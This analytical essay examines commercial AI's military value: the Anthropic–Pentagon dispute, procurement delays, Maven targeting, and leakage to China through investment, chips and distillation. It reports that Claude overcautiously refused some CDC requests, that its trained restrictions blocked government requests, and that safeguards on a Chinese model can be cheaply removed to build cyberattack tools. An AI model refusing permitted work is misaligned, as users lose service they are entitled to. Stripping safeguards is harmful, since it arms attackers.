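A failure at any step wastes the earlier ones, so the shares that pass each step are multiplied together. Suppose that 20 per cent of commercial spending pays for something an army could use, the army can obtain 80 per cent of that, it absorbs 25 per cent of what it can obtain, and 50 per cent of what it absorbs makes a difference in combat. The result is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.5, or 2 cents per commercial dollar, which matches the earlier guess for the conversion rate. On these invented numbers, raising absorption from 25 to 50 per cent would double the result,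 while perfect access would raise it by only a quarter.

### Which tasks commercial AI suits

Armed forces do a great deal of office work, such as writing reports, ordering spare parts and planning deliveries, and a commercial chatbot can help with it as it would in an insurance company. Nextgov reported in July 2026 that GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's chatbot platform, had almost 1.7 million users, more than half of the department's three million staff. That figure doesn't measure how often they used it or whether their work improved, and faster paperwork helps in combat only indirectly.

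Intelligence analysts work largely with text, images and recordings, which commercial models handle well. American intelligence and defence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a Northern District of California ruling in a lawsuit between Anthropic and the Pentagon. By January 2026 the company's usage policy for Pentagon work was less restrictive than its commercial one and allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations.

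Commercial AI models suit cyber operations because companies already train them to write and check software. Attackers can also tolerate many mistakes, since they may try a thousand ways into a network and need only one to work. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two new attacks that researchers found with a general-purpose model. One significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme intended to resist quantum computers. The other works against a version of the widely used AES cipher that has fewer rounds of scrambling than the standard version. Neither attack affected any system in use.

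General models can be too cautious for government work, however. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this. A military unit that asks about explosives or nerve agents could run into the same problem unless it has a version made for such customers.

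AI for weapons needs special data, hardware and testing. The internet has plenty of photographs of cars but few infrared images of camouflaged rocket launchers. Jamming may cut a small drone's link to a data centre, so its software has to run on a modest processor that the drone can carry. Testers can't reproduce everything an enemy might do to fool the software.

Software that is accurate enough to be very useful for sorting invoices can be too inaccurate for a weapon. Suppose a drone's software examines 10,000 vehicles, of which 50 are military, and classifies 99 per cent of each kind correctly. It will find nearly all the military vehicles but also flag about 100 civilian ones, so about two-thirds of the vehicles it flags will be civilian.

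According to the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), an appeals court ruling in the same dispute, the armed forces could deploy Claude to identify a target, decide that the conditions for an attack were met and launch a weapon. Anthropic argued that Claude could not yet do this reliably enough, given the possible consequences of a mistake. The case that commercial models suit military use is therefore strong for office work, intelligence and cyber operations, but much weaker for weapons, where commercial investment may help more by making components cheap than by supplying finished models.

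### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Armed forces can usually buy commercial AI, but a supplier may refuse or set conditions. Anthropic was at first a willing supplier. The Pentagon's security agency cleared the company for classified projects after an 18-month review, and in July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Throughout, its usage policy for Pentagon work prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

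In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

On 24 February Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and set a deadline of 5 p.m. on 27 February. If Anthropic still refused, the Pentagon would label it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The judge in California, Rita Lin, later pointed out that these threats contradict each other. The label implies that a product endangers national security, while using the act would imply that it is essential.

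Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, including non-military work. The war with Iran began on 28 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that the use of Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply-chain risk. On 6 March the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

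Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. In March, Judge Lin temporarily blocked most of the government's measures. In April, the D.C. Circuit appeals court refused to suspend the other designation. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference in how the military obtained AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Contractors had at first been ordered to boycott Anthropic. After the two decisions, MeriTalk reported, they could not use Claude in their work for the Pentagon but could use it elsewhere.

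The courts then reached final judgments that differed in the same way:

| Measure | What it did | Latest ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order, 27 February | Told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products | Unlawful (California, 27 August) |
| Hegseth's directive, 27 February | Barred contractors from any business with Anthropic | Unlawful (California, 27 August) |
| Designation under a defence procurement law | Labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk | Unlawful (California, 27 August) |
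| Exclusion under a 2018 supply-chain law | Kept Claude out of Pentagon systems and contractors' Pentagon work | Upheld, 2–1 (D.C. Circuit, 25 September) |

### The reasons on each side

The government's main argument is about who controls military operations. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said that the armed forces need full access to any model they build into sensitive systems, and that control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The D.C. Circuit majority accepted a practical version of this argument. The restrictions Anthropic trains into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The two sides had also disagreed about whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an ongoing military operation, which left the department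 unsure that the model would perform when needed.

Anthropic argued that it was describing the limits of its product, not judging military decisions. It said Claude was too unreliable for lethal autonomous warfare and AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

Judge Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. The written justification was a four-page memo that came after two of the three measures she reviewed. The memo expressed concern that Anthropic could access Claude after delivery, but the government later conceded that the company couldn't. Officials also kept negotiating with Anthropic after calling it a risk. The judge wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose its suppliers.

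The two courts applied different laws and stressed different facts about the technology. The California court stressed that Anthropic could neither enforce its contract remotely nor see how the Pentagon used the model. The Washington court stressed that training had already shaped what the model would do. Both can be true, since a company with no remote access can still deliver a model that declines some requests. But every developer shapes its models through training, and the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. On that reasoning, the difference between suppliers is whether the department trusts them.

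The Pentagon has not softened its position. *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) described an administration divided over the company. In October the BBC reported that the department had stopped using all Anthropic products. The latest known step came on 13 October, when Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026).

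### Companies that accepted the Pentagon's terms

Hegseth told Anthropic in February that the department had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. Google's Gemini was the first model on GenAI.mil, and in January Hegseth announced that the armed forces would also use Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI. OpenAI reached an agreement hours before the war with Iran began, without the constraints Anthropic had sought. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said the agreement still reflected limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous force. The main difference was that OpenAI tied those limits to existing law and Pentagon policy, which the government can change.

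Competition between suppliers makes the armed forces' access to commercial AI fairly secure. If one company refuses a military use and another's model is nearly as good, the armed forces lose little more than the time needed to switch. That delay can still be serious in a war, because staff have to reconnect the software, test it again and learn how the new model fails. Access would be much less secure if one laboratory were far ahead of the rest, or if several refused the same use.

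Companies may also struggle to win their employees' support. Some OpenAI and Google employees, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic. Investors noticed the dispute too. The venture firm 1789 Capital, which is associated with Donald Trump Jr., abandoned an investment in Anthropic worth hundreds of millions of dollars, at least as much as the Pentagon contract.

In the longer term, access could improve or worsen. Other companies may accept the Pentagon's terms to avoid the same treatment, or they may stay out of defence work because they would risk being blacklisted if negotiations failed. The technology trade association CCIA warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the appeals court's ruling adds to contractors' uncertainty about what counts as a supply-chain risk.

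### Cryptography and the National Security Agency

A government may also need to know what companies have discovered, which a purchase contract doesn't guarantee. The Pentagon's National Security Agency (NSA) breaks foreign codes and protects American ones. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the agency that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help to break encryption. They had not broken it but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The Trump administration asked them to pause this work, and it is unclear whether all of them did. Among other things, intelligence officials feared that China could steal the results.

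The New York Times had reported the request on 3 December. According to Faisal's (2026) summary of the report, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, the agency also wanted any further research confined to a small team that coordinated closely with it. The joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published with OpenAI on 5 December does not mention a pause. The companies wrote that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, reported them to the government and restricted access to the findings. They also agreed that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. On 8 December the NSA disputed the reports of a pause, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026).

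Whoever first learns of such a weakness may be able to read a rival's messages until the rival changes its encryption. The US government learned about these weaknesses because the companies chose to report them. It had not commissioned the work, and one of the two companies was on the Pentagon's blacklist. The NSA, whose research is secret, may already have known about some of the weaknesses. The episode is therefore stronger evidence that the state wants to control private discoveries than evidence that it could not have made them itself.

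The government can also influence laboratories without a contract. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several.

### Why armed forces absorb technology slowly

In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz argues that money and organisational change limit how quickly armed forces adopt a major innovation. The financial limit depends on what each unit costs and whether civilian industry already makes the underlying technology. The organisational limit depends on how well a force can change its habits, which Horowitz assesses by how much it spends on experimenting, how old it is and how narrowly it defines its main task. For example, an old navy that defines itself by one kind of ship will struggle to give that ship up.

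The two limits combine to give different patterns:

| | Little organisational change | Great organisational change |
|---|---|---|
| Low cost | Spreads quickly | New or flexible organisations adopt first (suicide bombing) |
| High cost | Rich states adopt first (nuclear weapons) | Very few adopt (aircraft carriers) |

Commercial investment moves AI towards the top row, because an army can rent a model for a small fraction of what the company spent on training it. But it has little effect on which column AI falls in. Using a model to plan attacks may mean changing who can see which data, who can approve a strike and which skills get officers promoted. A chatbot that drafts letters requires none of these changes, which helps to explain why GenAI.mil could gain users so quickly.

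Scharre's phrase "adoption competition" reflects the same reasoning. If rival armed forces can all obtain good commercial AI, the first to put it to use gains the advantage. His *Four Battlegrounds* (2023) therefore lists institutions alongside data, computing power and talent as what will decide the contest.

Horowitz's theory is harder to apply in advance than in hindsight, because an organisation's capacity to change may be visible only after it has been forced to change. Ukraine's armed forces adopted drones very quickly after 2022, when the alternative was losing the war. An army's peacetime record may therefore be a poor guide to what it could adopt in an emergency.

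### From trial to purchase

Even after a successful trial, a product can take more than a year to reach many soldiers, because the Pentagon plans its spending long in advance. A unit that successfully tried a new AI tool in May 2026 was too late for the fiscal 2027 request, which the department had published in April. If the tool got into the 2028 request, the money could not arrive before October 2027, some 17 months after the trial. If AI companies released a better model every six months, the unit would be at least two versions behind before it had bought anything. Officials can sometimes find money sooner by shifting it from other programmes, but this works better for a few hundred licences than for a whole army.

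Contract rules add to the delay. Bowne (2023), a military lawyer, surveyed decision-makers at AI companies and then interviewed some of them for the doctoral thesis *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts*. The companies saw the Pentagon as an attractive customer despite how it buys. They preferred negotiable contracts that were awarded promptly and let them improve a product during the work. Traditional defence contracts tend to fix the requirements at the start and impose rules with no equivalent in civilian business.

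Fixed requirements are a particular problem for machine learning. Contracts that specify the product and delivery date in advance work better for equipment such as trucks, because a machine learning developer often can't promise a certain accuracy before seeing the customer's data, and the model may need retraining when conditions change.

Bowne mainly recommends using "other transactions" more widely. These agreements are exempt from most procurement rules and let both sides negotiate freely. The recommendation fits the evidence from the Air Force's open awards, which drew in companies that the conventional programme missed. But the Pentagon has had authority for some of these agreements since 1989, so the law can't be the only obstacle. Bowne also recommends training officials to use the agreements.

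The survey evidence has limits. Bowne finished the thesis in February 2023, before most of the current boom and nearly three years before the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil. Managers who answer questions about defence contracts are also probably more interested in defence work than those who don't respond.

Negotiated contracts don't settle every disagreement. Anthropic's $200 million deal was an "other transaction", and the two sides still fell out over how the Pentagon could use the product. Ownership is another source of conflict. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* reports that the Pentagon published a strategy in August 2025 for acquiring intellectual property rights in military AI, and was in dispute with Anthropic within five months. If a company adapts its model using military data, both sides may want to control the result, because the armed forces want to be able to maintain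 it without the company and the company doesn't want to hand over the model its civilian business depends on.

### Replicator

The Replicator programme was an attempt to get around these delays. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defence secretary, announced in August 2023 that the Pentagon would field "multiple thousands" of autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months, or by August 2025 at the latest. They would operate in the air and at sea, and be cheap enough to lose in combat. They were meant to offset China's advantage in numbers of ships, missiles and troops.

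The Pentagon planned to spend about $500 million on Replicator in each of two fiscal years. If "multiple thousands" of systems meant 3,000, the two-year total allowed about $330,000 each, including software and testing. This is little for a weapon that has to cross long stretches of the Pacific, but far more than Ukraine's armed forces pay for a typical short-range attack drone.

The programme had delivered hundreds of systems by the deadline, according to press reports, but the Pentagon did not publish a full count. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that some of the chosen systems were unreliable, and that others were too expensive or too slow to make in the numbers needed. Some were unfinished, or little more than concepts, when officials selected them. The Pentagon also struggled to find software that could make large numbers of drones from different companies work together.

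Officials frustrated with this pace moved the work, including the unsolved problem of controlling many drones at once, to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. The Pentagon later requested $54.6 billion for the group.

Replicator's record is evidence against the idea that armed forces can absorb autonomous systems quickly once they have money and the attention of senior officials. But it is an imperfect test of commercial AI, because most of the suppliers were defence companies and slow production was as much of an obstacle as slow buying. Hundreds of systems in two years is also quick by Pentagon standards, where a major weapon often takes a decade. But the number delivered overstates how many systems the armed forces have absorbed, since it includes drones that no unit has yet learned to use.

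### Maven in the war with Iran

The Maven targeting system has got much further. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to pick out objects in drone video. Google worked on it at first, but let its contract lapse after employees protested. The data-analysis company Palantir now supplies the Maven Smart System, which combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence. It suggests targets and helps officers assign weapons to them.

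In the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026, Maven helped American forces to strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). This shows that the armed forces had absorbed the system, but it is weak evidence of how much Maven improved their performance, because it is unclear how many targets they would have struck without it. The number struck also depends on the supply of aircraft and missiles, the strength of the enemy's air defences and the number of targets planners had listed before the war.

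Counting targets also means counting every strike as a success. Suppose one army strikes 1,000 targets in a day, and 60 per cent of them are what its officers think they are and still matter to the enemy. Another army checks more carefully and strikes 700, of which 90 per cent meet that standard. The slower army has hit 630 useful targets to the faster one's 600, with 300 fewer munitions and 70 bad strikes instead of 400.

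Faster targeting can also leave less time for checking. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. If 20 teams shared the work, each would have just under half an hour per target. The US military said that humans made the final decisions, but the value of a human decision depends on how much time and information the person has. The rate alone doesn't establish how carefully reviewers checked the targets, because they may have examined many of them weeks earlier.

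A better measure would compare similar operations with and without the system, and count how many strikes hit what the officers intended. CEPA's estimate of how much AI raised the success rate of Ukrainian drone strikes comes closer, though it gives the extremes rather than an average. The Pentagon may have the data for another comparison. Maven reportedly ran Claude early in the war, and the Pentagon later removed it. If targeting became slower or less accurate after that, the difference would help show what a commercial model had contributed. The Pentagon has published no such comparison.

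One American strike hit a school in Minab, Iran. Amnesty International called the strike unlawful and put the death toll at 156, including 120 children. Human Rights Watch said it should be investigated as a possible war crime.

The causes are in dispute. According to Newsweek, press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and overreliance on AI, but the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, as Outlook India reported in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Both explanations could be true. If a database still listed a building under its former military use, software could have passed on the error without malfunctioning, and hurried officers could have missed it. But no public evidence establishes that this happened, or that any AI system selected the school.

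Claude's role is equally uncertain. Amodei said in June that Anthropic did not know whether anyone had used Claude in connection with the strike. He added that such use would not have crossed the company's red lines, because a human makes the final decision. The restriction on autonomous weapons that Anthropic and the Pentagon fought over in court would therefore not have applied to a system that suggests targets for officers to approve.

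## How commercial investment can strengthen a rival's military

Leakage is the part of a country's commercial AI investment that ends up strengthening a rival. For example, an American company might spend a billion dollars on a model, and a Chinese laboratory might then copy some of its abilities for a few million. A government that wants only prosperity has little reason to mind as long as the company still earns enough to keep investing, but one that wants relative power has to subtract the rival's gain from its own.

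In the illustrative formula, an extra commercial dollar changes a country's own military AI capacity by s − εD/C. Let R be the capacity that its rival gains from the same dollar, and let ψ again be how much the country minds its rival's strength. The country's relative position then changes by

s − εD/C − ψR

The first two terms come to about 1.1 cents with the earlier numbers. Leakage makes no difference if ψ is zero, but if ψ is one, the country's relative position worsens once the rival gains more than about 1.1 cents of capacity per dollar.

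Most leaked investment reaches the rival's companies before its military, so R also depends on the rival's conversion rate. If that rate is 2 cents per dollar, the same as at home, each dollar invested at home would have to add 57 cents to the rival's commercial AI before the home country lost ground. If the rival converts at 10 cents per dollar, that threshold falls to 11 cents.

The threshold is lower if governments care about the ratio of the two countries' capacities rather than the gap between them. The home country had $34 billion of capacity in the earlier example. If its rival had $10 billion, a gain to the rival of about 0.3 cents per dollar would be enough to worsen the ratio.

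Nobody has measured R, but the evidence covers four routes by which investment may leak to the rival: money invested in the rival's companies, published research and models, exported or smuggled chips, and models copied from their outputs.

### American money in Chinese AI companies

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, used the Crunchbase database to study investment in Chinese AI companies from 2015 to 2021. It found that 167 American investors took part in 401 deals, or 17 per cent of the deals it recorded. Those deals raised $40.2 billion, which was 37 per cent of the money Chinese AI companies raised in the period.

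The $40.2 billion is the total value of funding rounds that included American investors. If an American fund puts $10 million into a $100 million round, the whole $100 million counts. CSET doesn't know how much of the total came from Americans. If their share was a fifth, they invested about $8 billion over seven years.

According to Mondaq's *House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party Releases Findings*, the committee investigated five American venture capital firms and claimed they had invested more than $140 million in AI companies that support the Chinese military and more than $180 million in semiconductor companies that do so. The investments are on record, but whether a company "supports" the military is the committee's judgement. The word could cover anything from selling office software to making missile parts.

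### The outbound investment rules

The United States has restricted some of this investment since 2 January 2025, under a programme President Biden began by executive order in 2023. The rules apply to Chinese companies working on semiconductors, quantum technology or AI. American investors must notify the Treasury of some AI deals and cannot make others, depending on the AI system's purpose and the computing power used to train it. In about 21 months the Treasury received roughly 100 notifications, according to the US Treasury Department's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026).

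The US Treasury's proposal, published on 22 October 2026, would introduce much stricter rules to implement a law that Congress passed in December 2025. WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules to Restrict US Investments* (2026) explains that the rules would ban American investment in Chinese companies that develop any AI system. Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* attributes the change to the speed of AI progress, which makes it hard to identify advanced models by any single threshold of computing power. The proposed definition of an AI system covers anything that runs on a model, including agent software, industrial robots and drones.

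The stricter rules were not in force in early December. Public comments were due by 7 December, and the law requires a final rule by 13 March 2027. Until the Treasury issues it, the 2025 rules continue to apply, according to Steptoe's *COINS Act Codifies and Expands Outbound Investment Rules*.

The US Treasury's proposed rule would apply only to investments above $50,000 and would exclude many financial investments, including stock purchases (Wiseman and Tang, 2026, *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments*). It would therefore probably not affect most of the shares that index funds hold in Chinese military companies.

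The proposal tries to close another gap by having the Treasury also consider where a company does most of its business. The Treasury had struggled to justify reviewing an investment by the American firm Benchmark Capital in Manus, a Chinese AI startup that had moved its legal home to Singapore.

Enforcement may be limited. Congress authorised up to $150 million for the programme, but Skadden's *US Treasury’s ‘Reverse CFIUS’ Authority Is Codified and Some Restrictions Are Clarified* (2026) reports that the Treasury had requested less than $10 million and authority to hire seven people.

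### Whether other investors would replace the money

One objection to these rules is that money is replaceable, so a ban may cost the investor more than the target. Suppose a Chinese startup needs $20 million. An American fund would have provided it for 10 per cent of the company, but the ban prevents the deal, and the next investor asks for 11 per cent. If the company is later worth $1 billion, the ban has cost its founders $10 million. The American fund has missed a stake worth $100 million, less whatever its $20 million earned elsewhere. The Chinese military has lost nothing, because the startup still had $20 million to spend on engineers and chips.

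CSET's figures give the objection some support. Of the deals with no American participant, 92 per cent involved only Chinese investors, so the startups had plenty of domestic investors to turn to. Investors from other countries could also replace American ones. According to the news story *US weighs restrictions on investment in Chinese AI firms*, Luong, who worked on the CSET study, urged the US government to discuss this "backfilling" with its allies. The European Union has begun to consider its own programme.

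The usual reply is that investors also coach founders, introduce them to customers and engineers, and lend them a reputation that attracts other investors. A replacement investor in Shanghai with the same $20 million may lack the contacts in California. Investors' help matters most to young companies, and CSET found that 91 per cent of the American deals were at venture capital stages.

The help American investors give Chinese startups is a better argument for a ban than the money, though we can't tell from records of deals how much that help was worth. A ban also can't undo what founders have already learned, so its value depends on how much Chinese startups still have to learn from American investors. That has probably fallen as China's own venture industry has grown.

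### Published research and models

Publication is the cheapest way for a rival to gain from foreign research, because the rival doesn't have to buy, smuggle or copy anything. Joint research can also pass on unpublished know-how. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), a CSET study, describes a 2024 congressional investigation which found that federal research money had gone to researchers and institutions with close ties to China's defence sector. The University of Michigan then ended its partnership with Shanghai Jiao Tong University, and the University of California, Berkeley ended one with Tsinghua University.

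In 2023 and 2024, the first of those two Chinese universities won 15 AI-related military contracts and the second won seven. The contracts show that the universities work for the military, but not that American research contributed to that work. McFaul and colleagues warn that blanket restrictions on working with Chinese universities could damage American science.

Companies can also publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers, and the developer can't take it back. American companies keep their best models closed, so at present open-weight models probably transfer more technology from China to the United States than the other way.

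### Chips

Unlike a published model, a chip can be in only one place at a time. When chips are scarce, selling one to a rival leaves fewer for companies and armed forces at home, so the sale can raise both R and the price of inputs, p. But the seller can spend the revenue on designing better chips.

Company and customs records cover legal exports but not smuggled chips. Chinese companies can also use restricted chips without importing them, by renting them from cloud providers in other countries. The House Select Committee has accused the Chinese developer DeepSeek of evading export controls, according to HSToday's *U.S. House Select Committee Report*. Even if true, the allegation would not by itself show a military gain, because DeepSeek is a commercial developer.

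In December 2022, the United States blacklisted a research institute in Nanjing owned by CETC, a state-owned defence electronics group, from trade. Officials said the institute had a role in developing and acquiring AI chips for military modernisation. McFaul and colleagues found that the institute won five AI-related military contracts in the next two years, one worth $5.1 million.

Even an exact count of smuggled chips wouldn't be enough to calculate R, because most of the chips could be running commercial services such as shopping recommendations. The military might also need only a few chips, because running a finished model takes far less computing power than training one.

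### Copying a model from its outputs

In distillation, developers use a powerful model's answers to train a smaller one. The smaller model can then do some of the same tasks on modest hardware. AI companies routinely distil their own models, so the dispute is about distilling someone else's without permission.

Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, most of them collected by the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research organisation. According to the Reuters story, carried by AsiaOne as *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), researchers linked to the Chinese military use distillation widely. One military intelligence and cyber-warfare unit used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to summarise software code, then trained a Chinese model on the summaries and ran that model entirely inside military networks. At a university with close links to the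 weapons industry, researchers used Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku to produce training data for monitoring social media.

The military uses that sound most dangerous are weaker evidence of leakage. In one paper, researchers distilled an image-processing model so that drones could navigate and help with targeting after losing contact with their operators. Another paper describes running a target-recognition model on tactical hardware in simulated naval operations. The news story doesn't identify an American model as the source in either case, and an army that distils its own model isn't taking technology from a rival. The two American models the story does identify were far from the best available by 2026. The papers describe research, and units in the field may never have used the results.

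Anthropic accused operators affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba of using nearly 25,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June 2026, according to *Chinese military used OpenAI, Anthropic AI outputs to train their defence systems* (2026). That is about 640,000 exchanges a day, or about 26 a day per account. Even at an assumed price of 10 cents each, the exchanges would have cost less than $3 million.

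Anthropic can see the traffic on its own service, but it has to infer who was behind the accounts and what they did with the answers. It also competes with Alibaba. China's government rejects such accusations and argues that American companies have done similar things. Moonshot, another Chinese developer, denied the Trump administration's claim that it had built its Kimi K3 model through distillation.

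Trevor Koverko, co-founder of the AI data company Sapien, told Reuters that distilled models are still less capable than the models they learn from. But a drone needs to recognise only a few kinds of target, so a narrow distilled model may still give an army much of what it wants.

The routes can also replace one another. AsiaOne reports that China has embraced distillation partly because American export controls limit its supply of advanced chips. Chip controls may therefore reduce R by less than one would expect from the number of chips they block.

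### Military-civil fusion in practice

Once technology reaches Chinese companies, how much the Chinese military gains depends on how well it can use what they make. In 1978 Deng Xiaoping encouraged state-owned arms makers to also produce civilian goods. Hu Jintao introduced military-civil fusion in 2007, and Xi Jinping has since made it central to defence policy. Military-civil fusion aims to bring civilian technology into the armed forces and to make arms makers face more competition.

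McFaul and colleagues tested the policy on 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the Chinese military awarded in 2023 and 2024. They looked closely at the 338 organisations that won at least two. Of these, 243 were "nontraditional vendors", companies that don't report being owned by the state. These vendors won 764 contracts, more than either state-owned companies or research institutions, but their average contract was less than a quarter the size of a state-owned company's:

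| Type of supplier | Total value | Share of value | Average contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned companies | $242.9 million | 63% | $747,340 |
| Nontraditional vendors | $100.8 million | 26% | $170,048 |
| Research institutions | $43.4 million | 11% | $161,438 |

iFlytek Digital was the most successful nontraditional vendor, with 20 contracts, including one for speech processing and translation. PIESAT, a satellite-data company, and JOUAV, a drone maker, also did well. Most of the vendors are small, and two-thirds were founded after 2010. These vendors are different from the internet companies that pay for most of China's AI data centres, though they may use those companies' models.

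Sichuan Tengden went furthest into work previously done by state companies, selling the military a combat drone, the TB-001, which the Rocket Force has flown around Japan and Taiwan. This is one of the first known cases of a company outside state ownership supplying a complete weapons system. But Tengden's founder had been a senior engineer at a state aircraft design institute, and two regional governments invested heavily in the company, so it is hard to describe Tengden as a commercial company whose technology the military happened to need.

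The policy has worked only in part. Eleven of the 15 organisations with the most contracts were state-owned companies or research institutions with defence ties, and state companies are still largely protected from competition for major weapons. Nontraditional vendors won 61 per cent of the contracts that list them as bidders, about the same rate as state companies. This is weak evidence of open competition, because each notice lists only the three strongest bids. McFaul and colleagues can't tell whether the policy brought the new companies in or whether they would have come anyway as China's technology industry grew.

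The number of notices rose 20 per cent, from 1,039 in the last eight months of 2023 to 1,249 in the same months of 2024, although the study gives the increase as 16 per cent. The 2,090 notices that include a price total only $535.5 million over two years. If all $700 billion of commercial investment in the earlier example leaked at the threshold rate of 1.1 cents per dollar, China's military would gain about $8 billion of capacity a year, roughly 30 times the yearly value of these contracts. The comparison is crude, because the records leave out classified purchases and an army can download a model without paying for it.

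More recent records suggest that the Chinese military is drawing on commercial AI. *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026) describes procurement documents in which the military sought servers able to run DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen for a command system. The military has also explored using Chinese models on isolated networks to write software. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* reports on another CSET study, which found requests for drone swarms, deepfake tools and autonomous decision-making systems. These requests show what officers want, but it may be well beyond what their suppliers can deliver.

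### American companies that use Chinese models

China's investment also benefits American companies. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee published a joint report on American companies that use Chinese open-weight models. The committees obtained documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. They found that companies choose these models because they are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the leading American ones, and that no American open-weight model offers the same combination.

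Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen on servers in the United States. One helps with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), and another summarises roughly 250,000 customer support cases and calls a day. DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Because neither company has paid the developers anything, Chinese investors and taxpayers bear the cost of developing models that make American companies more productive, and the benefit hardly appears in spending figures.

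The two Republican committee chairmen see this mainly as a danger. They compare it to the spread of cheap Huawei and ZTE equipment through American telephone networks, after which Congress funded a $5 billion programme to remove the equipment. DoorDash estimated that replacing one of its Chinese models could take six months. Some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and China has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. Such restrictions would do less harm than losing a supply of spare parts, because a company could keep running the version it had already downloaded. But it would lose access to improvements, which matters more the faster models improve.

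The committees also warn that models can behave in ways that ordinary tests miss, and that Chinese developers are giving away powerful tools for cyberattacks. They cite an American developer's finding that a model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, which its American developer had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Removing the safeguards from Zhipu's model costs users a few thousand dollars. China is also at risk, because its rivals and ordinary criminals can download the model too.

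The chairmen want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and critical infrastructure. Airbnb could presumably keep using Qwen to answer its guests, but a defence contractor could not use it for Pentagon work. China's commercial investment would then still enrich some American companies but add very little to American military capacity.
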